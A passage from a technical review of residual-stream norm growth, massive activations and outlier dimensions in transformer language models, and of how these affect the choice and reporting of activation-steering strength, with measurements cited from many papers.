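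Both results favor the larger-weights explanation, but other measurements didn't fit it. With random input, the attention matrices produced outputs about five times as long as the real ones. The MLP outputs were also much too long, and random vectors activated about four times as many neurons as real streams did. No single MLP weight matrix grew at the expected rate. The share of active neurons did rise exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20, even for random input, so part of the growth seems to come from how the weights of an MLP work together. The second explanation could also be true at the same time.

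*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) notes that training usually includes weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and concludes that the normalization layers' learned gains are a more likely source of large outputs. Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, examined 16 pretrained models from 9 families and found that the gains change systematically with depth. In Llama 2 7B, the gains before the MLP rise almost steadily from layer to layer, and about 99% of the dimensions follow the same trajectory. Larger gains don't change ρ, but they can make a sublayer write a longer output. The cause of norm growth in GPT-2 XL remains unclear, though, because the 2023 tests had already multiplied the gains into the weight matrices and still no MLP matrix grew at the expected rate.

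Figliolia and Millidge wanted every layer to have the same influence on the stream, so they multiplied each layer's output by the stream's current scale, which normalization would otherwise have removed. Because the outputs pointed partly along the stream, each layer amplified it, and the norm grew exponentially. Training was so unstable that they changed the design to remove the part of each output parallel to the stream. This confirms that the second mechanism would produce exponential growth, but doesn't show that it operates in ordinary models.

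The 2023 researchers guessed that training favors norm growth because overwriting old content is easier than cancelling it. To cancel a vector w that an earlier layer wrote, a later layer has to write −w at the right length, but it receives only the normalized stream, which doesn't contain that length. Layers can instead write slightly longer vectors each time, without knowing the length of w, and the old content becomes a smaller share of the stream. At 4.5% growth per layer, something written at layer 5 has about a fifth of its original share by layer 41.

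They did not test this guess, and some evidence goes against it. The falling norms in the EleutherAI models suggest that some layers do cancel earlier content, perhaps because the model has learned to predict its scale. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports a similar result in Llama 3.1 70B, based on the cosine between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to. The cosine was negative in much of the first half of the model, so those layers were partly erasing what was there, and it turned positive around the middle. Growth through overwriting may still account for some of the information these models remove, but not all of it.

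### Norm profiles of recent models

Csordás and colleagues measured the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on grade-school math problems, using ten problems in most experiments. In the 70B model, the norm of the residual stream grew rapidly, while the norms of the sublayer outputs grew more slowly. They also divided the norm of each output by the norm of the stream, which gives the output's relative strength ρ. In all three models, this ratio dropped sharply near the middle and stayed low until the last few layers, where it rose again. In the Qwen 3 models, the ratio was steadier in the later layers, especially in the 14B version. The 32B version was the exception, with late layers that mattered more than its early ones.

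Three papers from 2026 report growth factors for residual norms. *Intrinsic Structure* and *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* each measured three models over part of their depth, and *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* measured a Gemma model across all 46 layers.

| Model | Layers covered | Growth in norm | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | analyzed range | 4.3 times | *Intrinsic Structure* |
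| Qwen3-8B-Base | analyzed range | 4.4 times | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| Gemma-2-2B | analyzed range | 1.5 times | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| GPT-J | five layers, stopping before the end | 3.1 times | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| Pythia | five layers, stopping before the end | 3.7 times | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| Llama | five layers, stopping before the end | 8.8 times | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
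| Gemma, 46 layers | first to last | 46 times | *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* |

The papers cover different ranges of layers, so only large differences between rows are meaningful. The 46-layer profile is the most detailed. Its mean norm is about 940 at layer 0, 3,300 at layer 12, 19,400 at layer 31 and 42,900 at the end. The norm grows roughly 10% per layer up to layer 31, more than twice the rate of GPT-2 XL. It has one large drop, from 29,200 at layer 42 to 25,100 at layer 43, then climbs steeply again. Anyone who extrapolated from layer 42 would overestimate the norm at layer 43 and choose a coefficient that is too large.

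Absolute norms differ even more between models than between layers. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, the norms of GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times larger than Llama's at each of the five layers. The gap between the 46-layer Gemma model and the model profiled in *GEMS* is even larger. A perpendicular vector of length 100 would have ρ = 2.5 at layer 25 of the *GEMS* model and turn the stream by 68°, but at layer 31 of the Gemma model it would have ρ = 0.005 and turn the stream by only 0.3°. A raw coefficient reported for one model is therefore almost no help in choosing a coefficient for another.

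### Pre-norm and sandwich-norm profiles

In a pre-norm model, each layer's input is normalized to a standard size, so a late layer needs larger weights or gains to match the norm of a large residual stream. Figliolia and Millidge argue that weight decay discourages the larger weights. Normalization also removes each token's norm from the layer's input, so the layer can match the stream's norm only on average.

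In a sandwich-norm model, the gain of the second normalization sets the length of each sublayer's output. Gains are typically exempt from weight decay, so they can grow with depth without penalty. Figliolia and Millidge saw similar problems in sandwich-norm models and in models that normalize only the sublayer's output, where the residual norm can rise rapidly.

The measurements don't give a simple rule for either design. *Intrinsic Structure* measured per-layer growth of 8% in the sandwich-norm Gemma-2-2B and 33% in the pre-norm Qwen3-8B-Base, which would suggest that sandwich norm slows growth. But the norm grew 46-fold in the 46-layer Gemma model, which has the same depth as Gemma 2 27B, another sandwich-norm model. These models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of normalization. The norm profile therefore has to be measured for each model.

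### Do large norms make deep layers weak?

An output of a given length rotates a long residual stream vector less than a short one. Sun and colleagues argue that norm growth therefore weakens a model's late layers, for the same reason that it weakens a steering vector. They removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models, without retraining, and tested each reduced model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Removing a deep layer, particularly one beyond the 18th, often barely lowered the score. BERT-Large, an older post-norm model tested on reading comprehension, showed the opposite pattern. Sun and colleagues then trained two 130-million-parameter LLaMA models that differed only in where normalization was placed, and the deep layers were the dispensable ones only in the pre-norm version.

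The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the normalized input of layer ℓ by √ℓ. This slowed the growth of the stream's variance, and models of up to 7 billion parameters trained to a lower loss. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) supports part of the diagnosis, finding in controlled experiments that deeper pre-norm models had higher variance at the last layer and made worse use of their layers.

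It is less clear whether norm growth causes the poor use of depth. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applied LayerNorm Scaling to its own models and found no improvement in the use of deep layers on three diagnostics. If anything, the scaling concentrated computation in earlier layers. Srivastava and Kanan reject the premise that growth is a defect. They replaced each layer's separate gains with a shared set, which a few learned numbers scale and rotate according to depth, and applied it to the input and output of each sublayer. The resulting models shrank each sublayer's input and amplified its output. At 1.3 billion parameters, the variance of the residual stream was 4 to 100 times larger than in the ordinary version, yet the models reached a lower loss than every alternative tested, including LayerNorm Scaling. Training also kept improving up to 512 layers.

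Deep layers can therefore still be useful when the residual stream's norm is large, provided that their outputs grow in proportion. The Llama 3.1 results fit this reading, since the outputs in those models don't grow as fast as the stream. Their deep layers still affect predictions, though. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, the computations of later layers changed little, but the prediction of the current token changed about as much as when they skipped an earlier layer.

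### Variation between tokens

A single norm per layer hides how much norms vary between tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva measured this variation in seven models. In the middle layers of the Llama and Qwen models, the norm's coefficient of variation at the last prompt token was typically 10% to 15%, and it was lowest after the final block. They also compared three groups of tokens at the layer three quarters of the way through.

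| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

The first and last columns matter most for steering because they cover the positions where operators usually intervene. Suppose the steering vector is perpendicular to the stream and its coefficient gives ρ = 0.5 at the mean norm. At last prompt tokens whose norms are within one standard deviation of the mean, steering then rotates the stream by 25° to 29° in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 18° to 47° in Gemma-2-9B-it. Using one coefficient per layer therefore has a nearly uniform effect in Llama but a very uneven one in Gemma.

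The values in the middle column are so large mainly because pooling all prompt tokens includes the first ones, whose norms are on a different scale. If one token in a 20-token prompt is 14 times as long as the others, that alone gives a coefficient of variation of 172%. A pooled figure above 100% is a sign of outliers and a poor measure of variation among ordinary tokens. Pooling can also reverse comparisons between models. Gemma-2-9B-it has by far the largest variation at the last prompt token but the smallest in the pooled column.

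Aparin and Gaintseva attribute Gemma's wide spread to its extra normalization after each sublayer. They did not test this hypothesis, and the mechanism isn't obvious. The extra normalization makes sublayer outputs more uniform in length, and adding outputs of similar length to every token should shrink the relative differences between tokens. For example, if two streams have norms of 50 and 100 and each gains 50 along its own direction, the ratio between them falls from 2 to 1.5. One might therefore expect less variation. The learned gains could undo this by stretching some directions far more than others. Only one of the seven models was a Gemma, so the cause could also be something else about that model.

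Instruction tuning also seems to affect how much residual norms vary. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had about the same variation as the instruction-tuned version at the last prompt token (8.8% against 8.0%), but seven times as much during generation (89.6% against 12.5%). Aparin and Gaintseva describe the base model as less stable when it generates without constraints. A profile taken from prompts alone would not have shown this difference, and a coefficient tuned on the instruction-tuned model could be much too strong or too weak for many of the tokens the base model generates.

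## Handling massive activations

Most outliers in a pooled norm profile come from massive activations, which are single entries of the residual stream hundreds to thousands of times larger than the typical entry. They occur in a few fixed dimensions at a few kinds of token, and one or two can determine the norm of the whole vector. An operator who overlooks them may choose a coefficient several times too large for ordinary text or build a steering vector that mostly reflects prompt length.

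### Where they sit

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call an entry massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer, taken over all token positions. In LLaMA2-7B, a short prompt produces about 40,000 entries per layer, and at most four of them are massive. They lie in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or newline. Text without a period or newline has only two. In one measurement the four magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the hundredth-largest was 10.6 and the median was 0.2.

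Massive activations appear abruptly, whereas ordinary norm growth is gradual. In LLaMA2-7B, across 100 text sequences, they appeared in the output of layer 2, stayed nearly constant until layer 30 and shrank in the last layers.

The dimensions and tokens differ between models. The first three rows of this table come from the same 2024 measurements. The last two come from *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025), which reports the positions of only the two largest values.

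| Model | Two largest magnitudes | Dimensions | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 1415, 2533 | first token, first period or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 2100, 4743 | first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 2070, 3398 | first token, delimiters, some words such as "and" |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 301 and 275 | 788, 1384 | first token |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9,057 and 5,757 | 458, 2570 | first token |

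Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B are similar in size, but their largest activations differ by a factor of 30. GPT-2 has massive activations only at the first token, while Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and LLaMA2-70B also have them at many commas, periods and short function words.

Prompt formatting can change which tokens have massive activations. *House of Cards* (2024), a study of the weights behind these activations, reports that a special beginning-of-sequence token always has them when it opens the prompt. In one example, adding that token removed the massive activations from the first delimiter. When it was absent, some first tokens in Mistral-7B had no massive activations. Norms recorded without the token may therefore reflect massive activations at different positions than when the model is in use.

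### What they do in an unsteered model

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether the values matter by overwriting them at the layer where they first appear. Setting the four values in LLaMA2-7B to zero raised its perplexity on WikiText, a measure of prediction error, from 5.47 to infinity and cut its average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized entries did no harm. Replacing the four values with their averages over 100 sequences left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. The later layers therefore rely on the values as constants, and the values vary little between prompts anyway. The largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.

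The constant works through attention. Each token compares its query vector with the key vectors of earlier tokens, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one. An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of this weight regardless of the text. From layer 3 onward in LLaMA2-7B, immediately after the massive activations appear, attention concentrates on the two tokens that have them. Those tokens contribute nearly the same vector to every position, like a bias term.

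Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations arise. In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP of layer 2 multiplies two projections of its input, so a few output dimensions grow with the square of the input's component along one direction. Any token whose input points in that direction gets a huge output in all those dimensions. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and that map turns it toward that direction. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first. Periods and newlines attend mainly to themselves in the early layers and develop massive activations in a similar way.

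Near the end of the network, one or a few sublayers write roughly the same values with the opposite sign, which returns the residual stream to an ordinary size. In Llama 3.1 8B, Raman and colleagues measured a write of −300.5 to dimension 788 in an early layer and a write of +299.75 in the last layer.

| Model | Layers that write the values | Layers that cancel them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B (32 layers) | 2 | 31 |
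| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 7 | 35 and 36 |

Most practical insertion layers fall inside these ranges. Measuring norms only at the first or last few layers could miss the problem.

RMSNorm explains why such different tokens act alike. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, entries of 2,622 and 1,547 give a residual norm of about 3,044 and an RMS of 47.6. Before the learned gains, dividing by the RMS reduces those two entries to about 55 and 33, and an ordinary entry of 0.2 to 0.004. The two large entries dominate the normalized vector, so the vector and the keys computed from it are nearly the same for all these tokens. Some attention heads learn to match those keys with the queries of most other tokens.

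### How they hide or magnify an added vector

If the entries of an ordinary token in LLaMA2-7B follow a normal distribution with a median magnitude of 0.2, their standard deviation is about 0.3 and the token's norm is roughly 0.3 × √4096, or 19. Real entries have heavier tails, so the true norm is probably somewhat larger. A perpendicular steering vector of length 9.5 has ρ = 0.5 at this token and turns its residual stream by 27°. At a first token with norm 3,044, the same vector has ρ = 0.003 and turns the stream by 0.2°.

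Choosing the coefficient from the average norm causes the opposite error. Take a 20-token prompt with one token of norm 3,044 and 19 tokens of norm 19. The mean is (3,044 + 361)/20, or about 170. Setting the coefficient to half the mean adds a vector of length 85, about 4.5 times as long as an ordinary token's residual stream vector. The table repeats the calculation for longer prompts and, in the last row, leaves out the first token.

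| Tokens averaged | Mean norm | Coefficient at half the mean | ρ at an ordinary token | Turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 170 | 85 | 4.5 | 77° |
| 200 | 34 | 17 | 0.9 | 42° |
| 2,000 | 20.5 | 10.3 | 0.54 | 28° |
| ordinary tokens only | 19 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 27° |

At ρ = 4.5, the earlier content of the stream reaches the next sublayer at 22% of its former size, so the output is likely to be incoherent. The operator might blame the steering direction when the average norm is the cause. The error also depends on prompt length, so a rule of "half the mean norm" steers far too strongly with short calibration prompts but reasonably with long documents. If the first period in the 20-token prompt also has massive activations, with a norm of about 930, the mean rises to 216.

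Aparin and Gaintseva saw the same dilution in real prompts, where the early tokens dominated the pooled variation until it included enough later ones.

### Cleaning the calibration data

For the Llama and Qwen families, the vocabulary test by Sun, Canziani and colleagues supports excluding the first token by default. Whether to exclude delimiters depends on the model. There is no reason to exclude them in LLaMA2-13B, and in LLaMA2-7B only the first period or newline matters. In Mistral-7B, words are affected as well as punctuation, so a list of punctuation marks would miss some tokens. Flagging tokens by their activation values is safer. The operator can check each token against the 2024 definition (an activation above 100 and about 1,000 times the median), print any dimensions that qualify and, if there are any, drop the token from the norm statistics. Because the definition is approximate,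 a token whose norm is many times the median norm is worth checking even if none of its activations qualify.

Using the median norm protects against outliers that the filter misses. In the 20-token example, the median is 19 with or without the first token, and it would fail only if more than half the tokens were massive. The median doesn't require deciding which tokens are outliers, but it also does not show where they are. An operator who plans to steer every position needs to know that the vector does nothing at some of them.

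Taking norms only from the last prompt token also avoids the first token. However, chat formats often end the prompt with a fixed newline or similar delimiter, and in some models that token may itself carry massive activations. A low coefficient of variation wouldn't rule this out, because massive activations are nearly constant. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B varies by only 5.5% of its mean, less than the 7% to 9% that Aparin and Gaintseva measured for the norm at the last prompt token in most of their models. A more useful check is to compare the last token's norm with the norms of ordinary words just before it.

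### Steering vectors that carry the outliers

Massive activations can also enter the steering vector itself if the averages used to compute it include the positions where they occur. Averaging over only ordinary positions avoids this, but some methods first average over all the tokens of each prompt. The formula in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), for example, averages a prompt's activations from the first position to the last.

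With such pooling, a difference in prompt length can be mistaken for a concept. Suppose the first token in every prompt has the two average values measured in LLaMA2-7B, 2,557 and −1,507, and no other token is massive. This token adds a vector of length 148 to the pooled average in 20-token prompts and one of length 119 in 25-token prompts. If the positive examples have 20 tokens and the negative ones have 25, the difference of means contains a component of length 30 in dimensions 1415 and 2533. An ordinary token's entire residual stream has a norm of only about 19, so this component would be larger than almost any real difference in meaning. After rescaling to length 1, the steering vector would point mostly along the two massive dimensions, and adding it to ordinary tokens would make them resemble attention sinks.

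Matching the lengths removes most of the component but leaves some noise. The largest value varies by 141 between sequences, or about 7 after averaging over 20 tokens. With 256 prompts in each class, the difference of means still has a random error of about 0.6 in that dimension, which is three times the median entry of an ordinary stream.

An operator can detect this kind of contamination by sorting the steering vector's entries by magnitude. In a random direction with 4,096 dimensions, the largest entry typically accounts for about 0.4% of the squared length. If one or two entries account for 10%, and they are in the same dimensions as the massive activations, the vector is probably contaminated. The best fix is to rebuild it from ordinary token positions. Setting those entries to zero and rescaling the rest to length 1 takes less work, and little should be lost if those dimensions hold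 only a constant. Zeroing is riskier when the same dimensions are also active at ordinary tokens, as happens in some models.

Recording activations after normalization, as Vu and Nguyen did for their refusal direction, limits the damage because the first token's activation then has about the same length as any other token's. That length is still concentrated in two entries, so the sorting check remains worthwhile.

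### Whether to steer those positions

With one fixed coefficient per layer, it barely matters whether massive tokens are steered. Steering the first token rotates its activation by only 0.2°, which leaves its keys almost unchanged.

The choice matters much more for methods that scale the vector to each token's own norm. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* does this for the tokens it steers during generation. Applied to the first token of LLaMA2-7B, ρ = 0.5 would mean adding a vector of length 1,500. The constant that attention relies on would fall to 89% of its normalized size, and a new component would appear in the keys that most later tokens attend to. This could do serious damage, since the model collapsed when its constants were zeroed, though a partial change may do much less harm. Skipping positions with massive activations is the sensible default for per-token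 scaling. Steering only generated tokens leaves out the prompt's first token, but in models such as Mistral-7B, the generated text may include new tokens with massive activations at periods and commas.

Steering before the massive activations form raises a separate problem. In layer 1 of LLaMA2-7B, the first token does not yet have a huge norm, so a steering vector can change its direction as easily as any other token's. The MLP in layer 2 then squares the component along the trigger direction. If the steering vector is perpendicular to both the residual stream and the trigger direction, the massive activation shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 + ρ²), where ρ is the steering vector's norm divided by the stream's. That leaves 80% of it at ρ = 0.5 and half at ρ = 1. Even half would dominate the normalization, so the attention sink would probably survive. A steering vector that points partly along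 the trigger direction is more worrying, because a large coefficient could in principle give ordinary tokens massive activations. Comparing the largest entries a few layers later, with and without steering, would show whether either effect has occurred.

Some evidence suggests that massive activations also make a model less sensitive to small disturbances in general. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, zeroed the six largest activations in Pythia 160M, a small language model. Its accuracy fell from 41% to 21%, and the share of predictions that survived a deliberately chosen disturbance of the token embeddings fell from 6.6% to 1.0%. Zeroing six random activations changed both figures only slightly. They propose that a dominant entry keeps a representation far from the points where neurons switch on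 or off. Because the model was small and its baseline robustness was already low, the result is weak evidence about how a large model would respond to steering.

### Outlier dimensions

Massive activations affect a few tokens, whereas outlier dimensions are large at nearly every token and so enlarge the layer normalization divisor throughout the sequence. Excluding the first token from a norm profile or taking the median norm across tokens does not remove the effect of outlier dimensions.

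Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 such dimensions out of 1,280 in a typical layer of their model, counting any dimension that ever exceeded 6. The outliers remained when the researchers used a version of RMSNorm with a single gain. They came to suspect that the cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each weight's update separately.

Sun, Chen and colleagues identified 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which contained massive activations. In other models, the two can overlap. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found values above 1,000 at the first token in dimensions 1806 and 1423 of Qwen3-235B-A22B. Dimension 1423 was also unusually large at most other tokens. Such a model requires filtering by both token position and dimension.

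Qiu and colleagues argue that outlier dimensions serve to rescale the other dimensions. A large entry raises the RMS, so RMSNorm shrinks the remaining entries. If rescaling is the outlier's only purpose, the model should suppress the outlier after normalization, and the learned gains in one of their models do this. Most gains were close to 1, but the gain in dimension 304, the model's outlier dimension, was as low as 0.004.

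The gains therefore cancel the outlier's direct contribution without undoing the division. Suppose a stream has an outlier entry of 40 and its other entries have norm 30, for a total norm of 50. An operator adds a vector of norm 15 that is perpendicular to the stream and zero in the outlier dimension. Before the gains are applied, ρ is 0.3 and the turn is 17°. If the gains remove the outlier dimension and leave the others unchanged, the sublayer receives steering and ordinary content in the ratio 15 to 30, so the effective ρ is 0.5 and the turn is 27°.

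The outlier also weakens the normalization's response to steering. At this strength, the earlier content shrinks only to 96%, rather than the 89% it would reach without the outlier, because the outlier still accounts for most of the divisor. The sublayer's input gets 7% longer instead of staying the same length, and with a very large coefficient it would approach 1.67 times its unsteered length. An operator who sees an outlier dimension should therefore calculate ρ after the gains at the reading layer and check how the length of the normalized input changes.

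Normalization gains are not always small. Raman and colleagues found that in the models they studied, the learned rescaling created a growing number of outlier channels in the normalized input. The gain can also be essential for massive activations. The 2024 study cites earlier work on LLaMA2-13B in which setting an unusual normalization weight to zero badly damaged the model. That weight belongs to dimension 2100, one of the two with massive activations. Reading the gains for the relevant dimensions, separately for the attention and MLP sublayers, shows whether they offset an outlier.

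### Whether training can remove them

Some recent models do not have massive activations. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has learned sink parameters that take over the first token's role. Qwen3-Next has gates in its attention layers, and Qiu and colleagues measured its largest activation at only 38.5. Both models still have outlier dimensions.

In controlled experiments, the size of massive activations depended heavily on design. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in each attention head. It performed as well as the standard version and had no massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 100 billion tokens and measured perplexity, the largest activation and the sink ratio, which indicates how strongly attention concentrates on sinks.

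| Version | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
| Sandwich norm, with inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 | 42.0% |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each entry | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |
| Pre-norm without weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 | 33.8% |

Attention sinks survived in every version, so they don't require massive activations. Sandwich norm cut the largest value by 86% because it limits how much one sublayer can add to the residual stream. Sandwich-norm models still need to be checked for massive activations, though. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), those in Gemma 3, which also uses sandwich norm, are large enough to cause numerical problems in 16-bit arithmetic.

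The effect of weight decay is disputed. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), based on closely spaced training checkpoints, attributes the growth of massive activations to weight decay, but in the 7-billion-parameter model above they tripled without it. The same paper suggests that large values can persist in training because the next sublayer in a pre-norm model receives a rescaled copy, so a large entry does little harm in the forward computation.

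Removing the outliers without a substitute tends to hurt training. When Qiu and colleagues capped activations in 2-billion-parameter models, a cap of 100 made training diverge, and a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss from 1.964 to 1.970. Replacing normalization with a bounded function forced them to use a much lower learning rate and raised the loss to 2.216, a far worse result than in the 7-billion-parameter experiment. When they added learned gates after attention and normalization, the largest activation fell from 6,000 to 430 and the loss improved to 1.951. Their results suggest that models need some way to rescale their activations, but that it doesn't have to be outliers.

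Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that the need for massive activations is more fundamental. Vemula gave models of 160 and 290 million parameters a second, protected stream and had them make predictions from that stream alone. The outlier reappeared there, smaller than in the standard model but more concentrated on the first token. A penalty meant to discourage writing to the protected stream sharpened the outlier instead. However, the outlier in the standard 290-million-parameter model was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it looks more like an outlier dimension than a classic massive activation. Normalizing the queries and keys also shrank the outlier to about a quarter of its size without worsening perplexity. The experiment shows that one redesign fails to remove the outlier, but it doesn't show that models need it.

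For someone steering an existing model, the debate over what massive activations do matters less than which ones the model has. One unsteered run is enough to identify them by listing the ten largest activations at the insertion layer, with their dimensions and token positions. Large values at one or two tokens call for the exclusions described above, while large values in the same dimension at every token call for a calculation that includes the gains.

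## Choosing the unit in which to state steering strength

Three papers can report the same added vector as a strength of 40, 2.5 or 0.4 because they divide its length by different quantities. This is harmless as long as the model, layer and direction stay the same and all tokens have similar residual norms. When one of these changes, a strength held constant in one unit no longer stays constant in the others.

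### One intervention in six units

In this invented but consistent example, the average residual norm at a layer is 100, excluding tokens with massive activations. An operator builds a steering vector from two sets of prompts, and the difference between their means has length 16. The operator also runs ordinary text through the unsteered model and takes the dot product of each token's residual stream with the steering direction v. These values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, which measures how much the stream naturally varies along v. The operator then adds a vector of length 40 along v.

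| Unit | The same intervention | What the unit holds constant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw coefficient | 40 | the length of the added vector |
| Multiple of the difference vector | 40/16 = 2.5 | the length relative to the gap between the two prompt sets |
| Fraction of the layer's average norm | 40/100 = 0.4 | the relative strength at a typical token |
| Fraction of each token's own norm | 0.4 | the relative strength at every token |
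| Target concept score | 0.4/√1.16 = 0.37 | the final angle between the stream and v |
| Multiple of natural variation | 40/5 = 8 | the length relative to the spread of ordinary text along v |

The concept score of 0.37 is for a token with norm 100 whose stream is perpendicular to v.

Suppose the operator reuses one of these numbers at a later layer, where the average norm is 300, the difference vector has length 24 and the standard deviation along v is 10. The next table gives the length of the vector the operator would add there with each unit.

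| Number kept | Typical token (r = 100, c = 0) | Long token (r = 200, c = 0) | Token already about the concept (r = 100, c = 0.16) | Typical token at the later layer (r = 300, c = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw coefficient, 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2.5 difference vectors | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.4 of the average norm | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| 0.4 of the token's own norm | 40 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
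| Concept score of 0.37 | 40 | 80 | 23 | 120 |
| 8 standard deviations | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Steering strength can be stated as a raw coefficient, a multiple of the difference vector, a fraction of the average norm or a multiple of natural variation. With any of these units, steering adds one fixed vector to every token at a layer, so the units are interchangeable within that layer. At the later layer, the four settings add vectors of length 40, 60, 120 and 80, respectively, which turn a typical residual stream vector by 8°, 11°, 22° and 15°.

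When a token has twice the average norm, the fixed vector of length 40 has a relative strength of 0.2 and turns the residual stream by 11°. Scaling the vector to the token's own norm doubles its length and keeps the turn at 22°. At the last prompt token, the choice between the two methods matters little in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where norms are nearly uniform, and much more in Gemma-2-9B-it, where they vary widely.

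With a target concept score, the size of the steering vector also depends on what the token already contains. For the token that is already about the concept, adding a vector with 0.4 of the token's norm would raise the concept score from 0.16 to 0.49. Reaching a target of 0.37 requires a vector of norm only 23. If a token's score already exceeds the target, the formula gives a negative coefficient, so steering would weaken the concept there unless the code sets negative values to zero.

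### What published experiments hold constant

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* states steering strength as a fraction of each token's residual norm, because residual norms vary with depth and between model families. This let the paper search the same grid, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. It also used that grid for four ways of building the direction, so the added vector has the same length for each method at a given fraction.

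In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built vectors for behaviors such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty in three smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the long reasoning of its R1 model. The raw difference vectors weren't comparable because the behaviors occur in passages of different lengths. The researchers therefore rescaled each vector to the norm of the layer's mean activation vector. On 50 new tasks, adding a vector generally increased its behavior, and subtracting it reduced the behavior.

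The mean of the tokens' residual streams has a smaller norm than the streams have on average, because streams that point in different directions partly cancel. If every stream has norm r and the average cosine between two streams is κ, the mean vector has norm r√κ, which is 0.71r for κ = 0.5 and 0.5r for κ = 0.25. "Scaled to the mean activation" and "scaled to the mean norm" can therefore describe quite different strengths.

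*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how fear steering affects a vision-language model's judgment of hazards, argues against using the residual norm as the unit. It measures strength in multiples of the difference vector, so a multiplier of 1 equals the average difference between the model's states for threatening and neutral scenes. At layers 22 to 24, the mean residual norms were about 244 to 391, and the difference vectors had lengths of 33 to 59. A steering vector one residual norm long would be about seven times as long as the difference vector, which the paper predicts would produce degenerate text.

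This is a good argument against a strength of one full norm, but not against stating strength as a fraction of the norm. A fraction of about 0.14 would add the same vector as a multiplier of 1. Stating strength as a multiple of the difference vector also has a weakness, because the prompts determine that vector's length. If half of the positive examples fail to show the behavior, the difference vector is about half as long, and the same multiplier adds half as much.

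*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) combines the two approaches in a study of seven behaviors in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each layer, Raj rescales the seven difference vectors to their average length and varies a multiplier from −2 to 2. Raj also defines relative strength as the length of the added vector divided by the layer's mean residual norm, so that readers can compare strengths across layers and model families.

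Rescaling the difference vectors to a common length makes a multiplier of 1 add a vector of the same length for every behavior, but that length no longer matches the original difference vector's. If two difference vectors have lengths 8 and 24 and both are rescaled to 16, a multiplier of 1 adds twice the original vector for the first behavior and two thirds of it for the second.

Aparin and Gaintseva argue against stating steering strength as a single number. Adding a vector changes both the length of the residual stream and its angle to the concept direction, so they recommend specifying the two separately. Their study of seven models found that the angle carries most of the information about concepts, but the norm still affects stability and what happens downstream. Normalization removes the length from the next sublayer's input, but later outputs still turn a longer stream less.

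### Comparing models of different sizes

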